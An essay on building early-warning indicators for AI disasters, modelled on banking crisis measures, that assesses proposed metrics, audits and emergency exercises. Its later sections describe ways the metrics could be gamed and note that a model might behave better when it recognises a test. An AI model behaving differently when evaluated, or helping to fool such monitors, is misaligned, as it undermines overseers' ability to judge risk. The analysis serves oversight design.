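A disaster would prove the pessimists right, but too late to prevent the harm, and a long quiet period would prove little. Suppose one person puts the chance of a 2008-scale failure within ten years at 3% and another puts it at 30%. If the decade passes without one, the likelihood ratio in favour of the first person is only 0.97 / 0.70, or about 1.4. The quiet decade could also be the result of luck rather than good oversight. Useful evidence therefore has to be about the mechanisms, such as whether developers underestimate the dangers of their own models and whether anyone acts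 on warnings.

Officials also don't need certainty, only enough evidence to choose. Drehmann and Juselius (2012), in *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, a draft paper by two economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), worked out the choice facing a bank supervisor who has no useful warning signal. The supervisor should take a precaution permanently if

cost of precaution < chance of crisis × share of loss prevented × cost of crisis

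If AI has a 3% chance of causing a $3 trillion loss, the expected loss is $90 billion. A precaution that would prevent half of it is already worth taking if it costs less than $45 billion. Employing 100 supervisors for ten years at $1 million a year each would cost $1 billion, and would pay for itself by preventing just over 1% of the expected loss.

Measurement matters for the expensive decisions. If a long pause by every developer cost $100 billion and prevented half the loss, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of failure was above 6.7%. Raising an estimate from 3% to that threshold takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. In practice, the question is settled when the evidence puts the probability clearly above or below the threshold for the decision at hand.

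### What makes a good indicator

An indicator is a repeated measurement whose value should change the estimate. A good one for this purpose meets four criteria.

- Its readings differ between a world heading for a failure and one that isn't. The number of safety papers a developer publishes is a poor indicator, because careful and careless companies can both publish a lot.
- It moves early enough for someone to act. Drehmann and Juselius want a signal at least one and a half to two years before a banking crisis, because new rules take time to work. They also don't want it more than about five years ahead, because political pressure against a precaution grows while a boom continues.
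- Developers can't easily improve the reading without reducing the risk.
- Somebody has the access and the legal power to collect it.

AI supervisors will probably have to accept less advance warning, because a signal two years before a failure might describe models that developers have since replaced. They may have to act on readings only a few months old.

### How financial indicators performed

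Economists have tested early-warning indicators on dozens of banking crises. The best known is the credit-to-GDP gap, which is the difference between a country's debt ratio and that ratio's long-term trend. The ratio is the debt of households and non-financial companies as a percentage of annual output. If the trend is 150% and the ratio reaches 160%, the gap is 10 percentage points.

In *Early warning indicators of banking crises* (2018), Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann looked for the threshold that best separated the three years before a crisis from quiet periods. They also tested debt service, the share of income spent on interest and repayments. The last column below shows the share of crises flagged divided by the share of quiet periods flagged, a rough likelihood ratio.

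| Warning signal | Crises flagged | Quiet periods flagged by mistake | Rough likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-to-GDP gap above 9 points | 80% of 30 | 21% | 3.9 |
| Household debt service 1.4 points above its 20-year average | 68% of 19 | 13% | 5.3 |
| Total debt service 0.4 points above average, after a property boom | 67% | 8% | 8.5 |

These ratios make the indicators look somewhat better than they are, since each indicator had twelve quarters to flag a crisis. Aldasoro and colleagues put the chance of a crisis once the gap passes 9 points at around 50%, not 80%, because many of the warnings were false alarms.

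Some of the false alarms were early warnings. The credit gap often passed its threshold five to seven years before a crisis, and the study counted any warning more than three years ahead as a false alarm. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), also from the BIS, found that the credit gap was the best indicator well before a crisis and debt service the best closer to it, so a supervisor would want both.

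The 2018 study also published readings for June 2017, which allow a small test against later events. Canada, China and Hong Kong were above the main thresholds for both the credit gap and debt service, but none had a systemic banking crisis in the next three years. Chinese property developers began to default in 2021, so the warning for China may have been early rather than wrong. Even so, an official who acted on it in 2017 would have had to defend the decision for years.

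Economists still disagree about how to calculate the gap. Hamilton and Leff (2020), in *Measuring the Credit Gap*, found that the growth in the debt ratio over five years gave more reliable predictions. Giese, Andersen and colleagues found that the standard gap had given warning of past British banking trouble, but cautioned that it might not do so again. Experts still can't agree on the formula after so many crises, so AI supervisors shouldn't expect to get theirs right at the first attempt.

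A second kind of indicator is meant to show which firms are most dangerous. *SRISK* (Brownlees and Engle, 2017) estimates how much capital each financial firm would lack if the stock market fell by more than 10% in a month. For example, a bank might have $95 of debt and shares worth $10 in total. If its shares usually halve in such a fall, it would be left with $5 of equity, and its debt and equity would total $100. If a safe bank needs equity of 8% of that total, or $8, this one would be $3 short, so its SRISK is $3.

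The SRISK ranking for early 2005, calculated using only data available at the time, put Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers at the top. By the end of September 2008, four of the five had failed or needed a rescue. That result is impressive, but SRISK gave little warning of when the crisis would come. The total for large American firms stayed near $100 billion until July 2007, a month before banks became wary of lending to one another. It then quadrupled in about six months and peaked at roughly $800 billion after Lehman failed.

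The early rankings also missed Citigroup and AIG, which seemed to have enough capital until July 2007. SRISK uses published balance sheets and share prices, so it leaves out off-balance-sheet obligations. Citigroup's investment vehicles were off its balance sheet, and AIG's swaps committed it to payments far larger than any debt shown in its accounts. An AI indicator built from public information about released models would likewise leave out internal deployment.

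SRISK's record at predicting which firms would need help is mixed. Among 95 American firms, adding SRISK to a statistical model of which ones received emergency money from the Federal Reserve raised the model's explanatory power only from 18.2% to 21.5%. But *Systemic risk in Danish banks* (2016), a paper from Denmark's central bank, calls SRISK "a very good predictor" of which Danish banks needed public capital.

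Greenwood and colleagues estimate a 40% chance of a financial crisis after a debt-fuelled boom, compared with 7% in normal times. The corresponding odds are 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67 and 0.07 / 0.93 = 0.075, which gives an odds ratio of about 8.9.

Multiplying an estimate of the risk of an AI disaster by 8.9 would be wrong, mainly because the ratio concerns financial crises and the AI boom hasn't clearly met the study's debt condition. The ratio also compares booms with calm periods, so it exaggerates the effect for anyone whose starting estimate is an average of the two. It doesn't prove that the debt caused the crises, or show how many crises came without a boom.

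Samuel Hanson, one of the study's authors, said in October 2026 that "the lights are flashing orange", according to The Business Times' *Why the AI boom may pose more peril to US markets*. He compared the economy to a dry forest and called it absurd to ask whether a crisis was imminent. Among other things, he worried about bank lending to private equity and private credit funds. That lending grew by 26% in 2026, which is a good reason for bank supervisors to act but isn't evidence of whether AI developers can control their models.

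### Measures designed for AI

Mehta has proposed four measures for models that developers use internally. The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how much harm a model could do if it misbehaved:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the computing used to train the model. *A* is the model's autonomy, scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the sector. *R* is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect, scaled so that the most widely deployed model scores 1.

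Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the time experts spend attacking the model to find its faults, and counts hours more heavily when testers are independent and have deeper access. An hour with access to the model's weights counts in full, while an hour through an ordinary customer's interface counts for a fifth. The Alignment Robustness Score, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely when testers give it hostile prompts or long tasks.

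The Capability Surge Index applies to the whole sector. It tracks how fast total ECAR is growing across the most important developers, along with new dangerous capabilities and progress on standard tests of AI agents. Mehta wants it to work like the credit-to-GDP gap, which bank supervisors use to help decide whether banks need extra capital. If the index rose, officials would have to respond publicly, but they could choose how much to tighten the rules.

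In Mehta's worked example, about 400 researchers at one developer use an agent called Model X. Its training took 3 × 10^26 operations. It scores 0.70 for autonomy because it has many tools and a lasting memory but can't put code into service by itself. It scores 0.15 for reach, since the code it writes can end up in the company's products. The central estimate is

3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 ≈ 3.2 × 10^25

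However, the developer has only partly disclosed which tools Model X can use, so Mehta takes the top of the plausible range for each score, 0.85 and 0.25. This doubles ECAR to 6.4 × 10^25 and moves Model X into the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10^25.

A model in that tier needs 1,000 weighted hours of testing. Model X has had 1,680 hours, but most of them count for little.

| Who tested Model X | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Weighted hours |
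|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| An outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | – | – | 588 |

Model X also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the required 0.75. The developer would have to isolate it from most of the network and stop it from sending code towards products until an independent audit. The developer also couldn't give it more users or tools. These thresholds are illustrative, and Mehta had not piloted any of the measures when the paper appeared in July 2026.

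### How a developer could beat them

A developer could lower ECAR by splitting the model. If it ran Model X as two slightly different models that each served half the users and systems, each would have a reach of at most 0.125 and an ECAR of 3.2 × 10^25. Neither would be in the strictest tier, although together they could do as much harm as before. Banks did something similar when they moved loans into conduits. A supervisor could prevent this by adding related models together. Mehta's own remedies are to use fixed tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publish the developer's score beside the standard one, and conduct audits with penalties for serious misreporting.

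ECAR can also mislead when nobody is gaming it, because its scores are relative. If a rival released a model with twice the reach of the current leader, Model X's score would halve, and Model X would leave the strictest tier without having changed. If every developer made its agents more autonomous at the same rate, no autonomy score would rise. This seems a serious flaw in a measure meant to reveal risk building up across the sector, though Mehta considers it an advantage that the scale moves with the sector. A fixed scale would avoid the problem.

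The testing requirement is easy to meet. Model X is 412 weighted hours short, and its developer could make that up with 1,373 more hours from its own staff, which is less than one person's working year. The staff might spend those hours repeating attacks that had already failed. Mehta suggests discounting repeated work, but a limit on how much in-house testing can count would be easier to enforce.

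A developer could raise the robustness score by training a model on tasks like those in the test, and a model might behave better if it recognised that it was being tested. Secret tests that change every few months would help more with the first problem than the second.

The Capability Surge Index has two other weaknesses. A developer can hold it down by taking longer to decide that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The index also depends partly on progress in standard tests, where scores can hardly rise once models get nearly everything right. The index could therefore fall while models were improving quickly.

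### Nine indicators to collect now

Simpler measurements would answer more of the question, and supervisors could start collecting several of them under their existing powers. The thresholds in the last two columns are judgements made for this table, not published standards.

| Indicator | Blind spot | Reading in late 2026 | Who could collect it | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
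| Time from first internal use of a model to first outside test | Unseen activity | No regular figures; few testers get a model more than a few weeks before release | EU AI Office; California | Over 6 months | Under 1 month |
| Gap between developers' and outsiders' results on the same model | Self-measurement | No matched figures | UK AISI; CAISI | Developers find less danger in three-quarters of comparisons | They find less in about half |
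| Releases stopped or delayed by an outside tester's findings | Paid checkers | No publicly known case of a stopped release | Outside testers; state auditors | None by the end of 2028, despite serious findings | Several, with published reasons |
| Share of serious new flaws that work on three or more developers' models | Common exposure | Not measured for current models | UK AISI; a coordinator like Mehta's | Over half | Under a tenth |
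| Share of critical services that would stop within a day without one developer's models | Common exposure | Not measured | Bank supervisors; CISA | Over a quarter | Under 5% |
| Faults that recur after a developer has reported a fix | Unheeded warnings | OpenAI's agents were back online a day after hacking tests resumed in July | State incident offices; auditors | Another serious case by the end of 2027 | None for two years, with outsiders checking |
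| Time from first harm to disclosure | Unheeded warnings | Median of 70 days in Manifold's 59 cases | California; EU AI Office | Over 90 days | Under 15 days |
| Full-time supervisors who can demand access to developers | All five | EU AI Office has over 125 staff, with other duties; CAISI can't demand access | Anyone, from public budgets | No such American team by 2028 | At least 75 for the five largest developers |
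| Insurers' terms for AI losses | All five | Standard wording to exclude generative AI available in America since January 2026 | Insurance regulators | Most policies exclude losses that hit many customers at once | Most cover them and charge less for audited models |

The second and fourth indicators are the most informative because they measure the suspected faults directly and an outsider can collect them without trusting the developer's results. The staff count is easy to collect and hard to fake, but it is weak evidence because examiners can have full access and still fail to act in time, as Silicon Valley Bank's did.

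If no releases are stopped, testers may have no influence, or developers may be fixing serious problems before anyone has to stop a release. To tell which, testers would have to publish how many serious problems they found as well as how many releases they delayed.

Disclosure times can also mislead. A developer that searches its old records will find incidents from months ago and appear slower than one that never looked. Anthropic found its fourth case this way. Supervisors should therefore report recent incidents separately from those found in old records.

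Insurers' terms are worth watching because insurers have their own money at stake. But an insurer may exclude AI because it can't estimate the risk, so an exclusion doesn't necessarily mean the risk is high. Insurers can also charge far too little to cover rare losses that happen together, as AIG did with its credit default swaps.

Even with decades of data, the financial signals in the table above reached likelihood ratios of only roughly 4 to 8, so an untested AI indicator deserves much less weight. A ratio of 2 for a bad reading and one-half for a good one would be reasonable. Starting from 3%, one bad reading would raise the ten-year chance to 5.8%, below the 6.7% that would justify the $100 billion pause. Two would raise it to 11% and three to 20%, while three good readings would lower it to 0.4%. These calculations assume independent readings, but hiring more supervisors would probably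 also shorten disclosure times, so counting both in full would overstate the drop in risk.

### Three tests worth running

Regular indicators take years to build up a record. A few deliberate tests could produce strong evidence sooner.

In an **unannounced re-evaluation**, outside testers would choose recent models at random, after the developers had committed to their own results, and measure the models' dangerous capabilities again using some of the developers' tests and some new ones. They would count how often the developer had found less danger than they did. If developers made only honest errors, equally often in each direction, they would find less danger in 15 or more of 20 comparisons only about 2% of the time. If they understated danger four times out of five, this would happen about 80% of the time. A count of exactly 15 would favour understatement at that rate over honest error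 by about 12 to 1, and a count of 16 by about 47 to 1.

Even 12 to 1 is stronger than any likelihood ratio in the financial table, but it applies to one blind spot, not to the chance of a disaster. Developers could understate danger without causing a 2008-scale failure, just as many banks have understated their risks and survived. These ratios also hold only if the comparisons are independent, so 20 tests of similar models from one developer would be weaker evidence. The outsiders would need as much time and access as the developer had, or they might find less danger because they had looked less hard. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to models on the European market, so it could start these comparisons without a new law.

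In June and July 2026, OpenAI's staff received warnings about its agents and underestimated the warnings. To find out whether that was unusual, an auditor could arrange for a few internal agents to do something forbidden but harmless, such as sending a fake password to a server the auditor controls, without telling the monitoring staff. The auditor would record whether anyone noticed, how long the alert took to reach someone with the authority to pause the work, and whether that person paused it. Companies already test their employees similarly with fake phishing emails.

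If an auditor planted 300 instances of misbehaviour and all of them set off an alarm, that would suggest the system misses fewer than about 1% of instances of that kind. The auditor would have to change the kind of misbehaviour each time, or developers would tune their monitors to the test. Far fewer trials would be enough to show whether managers pause when they should, because even two or three failures out of ten would be alarming.

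**An emergency exercise across the sector** would start with a message telling the five largest developers and a sample of banks, hospitals and electricity companies that a new jailbreak works on every leading model and that attackers are using it. The developers would have to find and restrict every affected system, including internal ones. The customers would switch to a substitute for an hour at a quiet time of day, since many backup plans fail in practice. Mehta suggests other scenarios, including an employee stealing a model and capabilities rising suddenly at several developers. Mehta would also compare responses under the proposed system with those under existing arrangements.

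This exercise could change the overall estimate most, because it tests the least certain of the estimate's three factors, the chance that nobody contains a failure in time. Organisers should set a pass mark in advance. It would be reasonable to require every developer to restrict the affected models within two hours and nine in ten customers to keep their essential services running. Organisers should repeat the exercise six months later without warning. British officials found serious gaps through their 2004 banking exercise and left them open, so a second run that exposed the same gaps would be more worrying than a poor first result.

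In the United States, all three tests would currently require developers' consent. One refusal would be weak evidence of a problem, since a company might reasonably worry about trade secrets or disruption to its customers. If four developers took part and a fifth refused the same terms, supervisors would have good reason to look at the fifth first.
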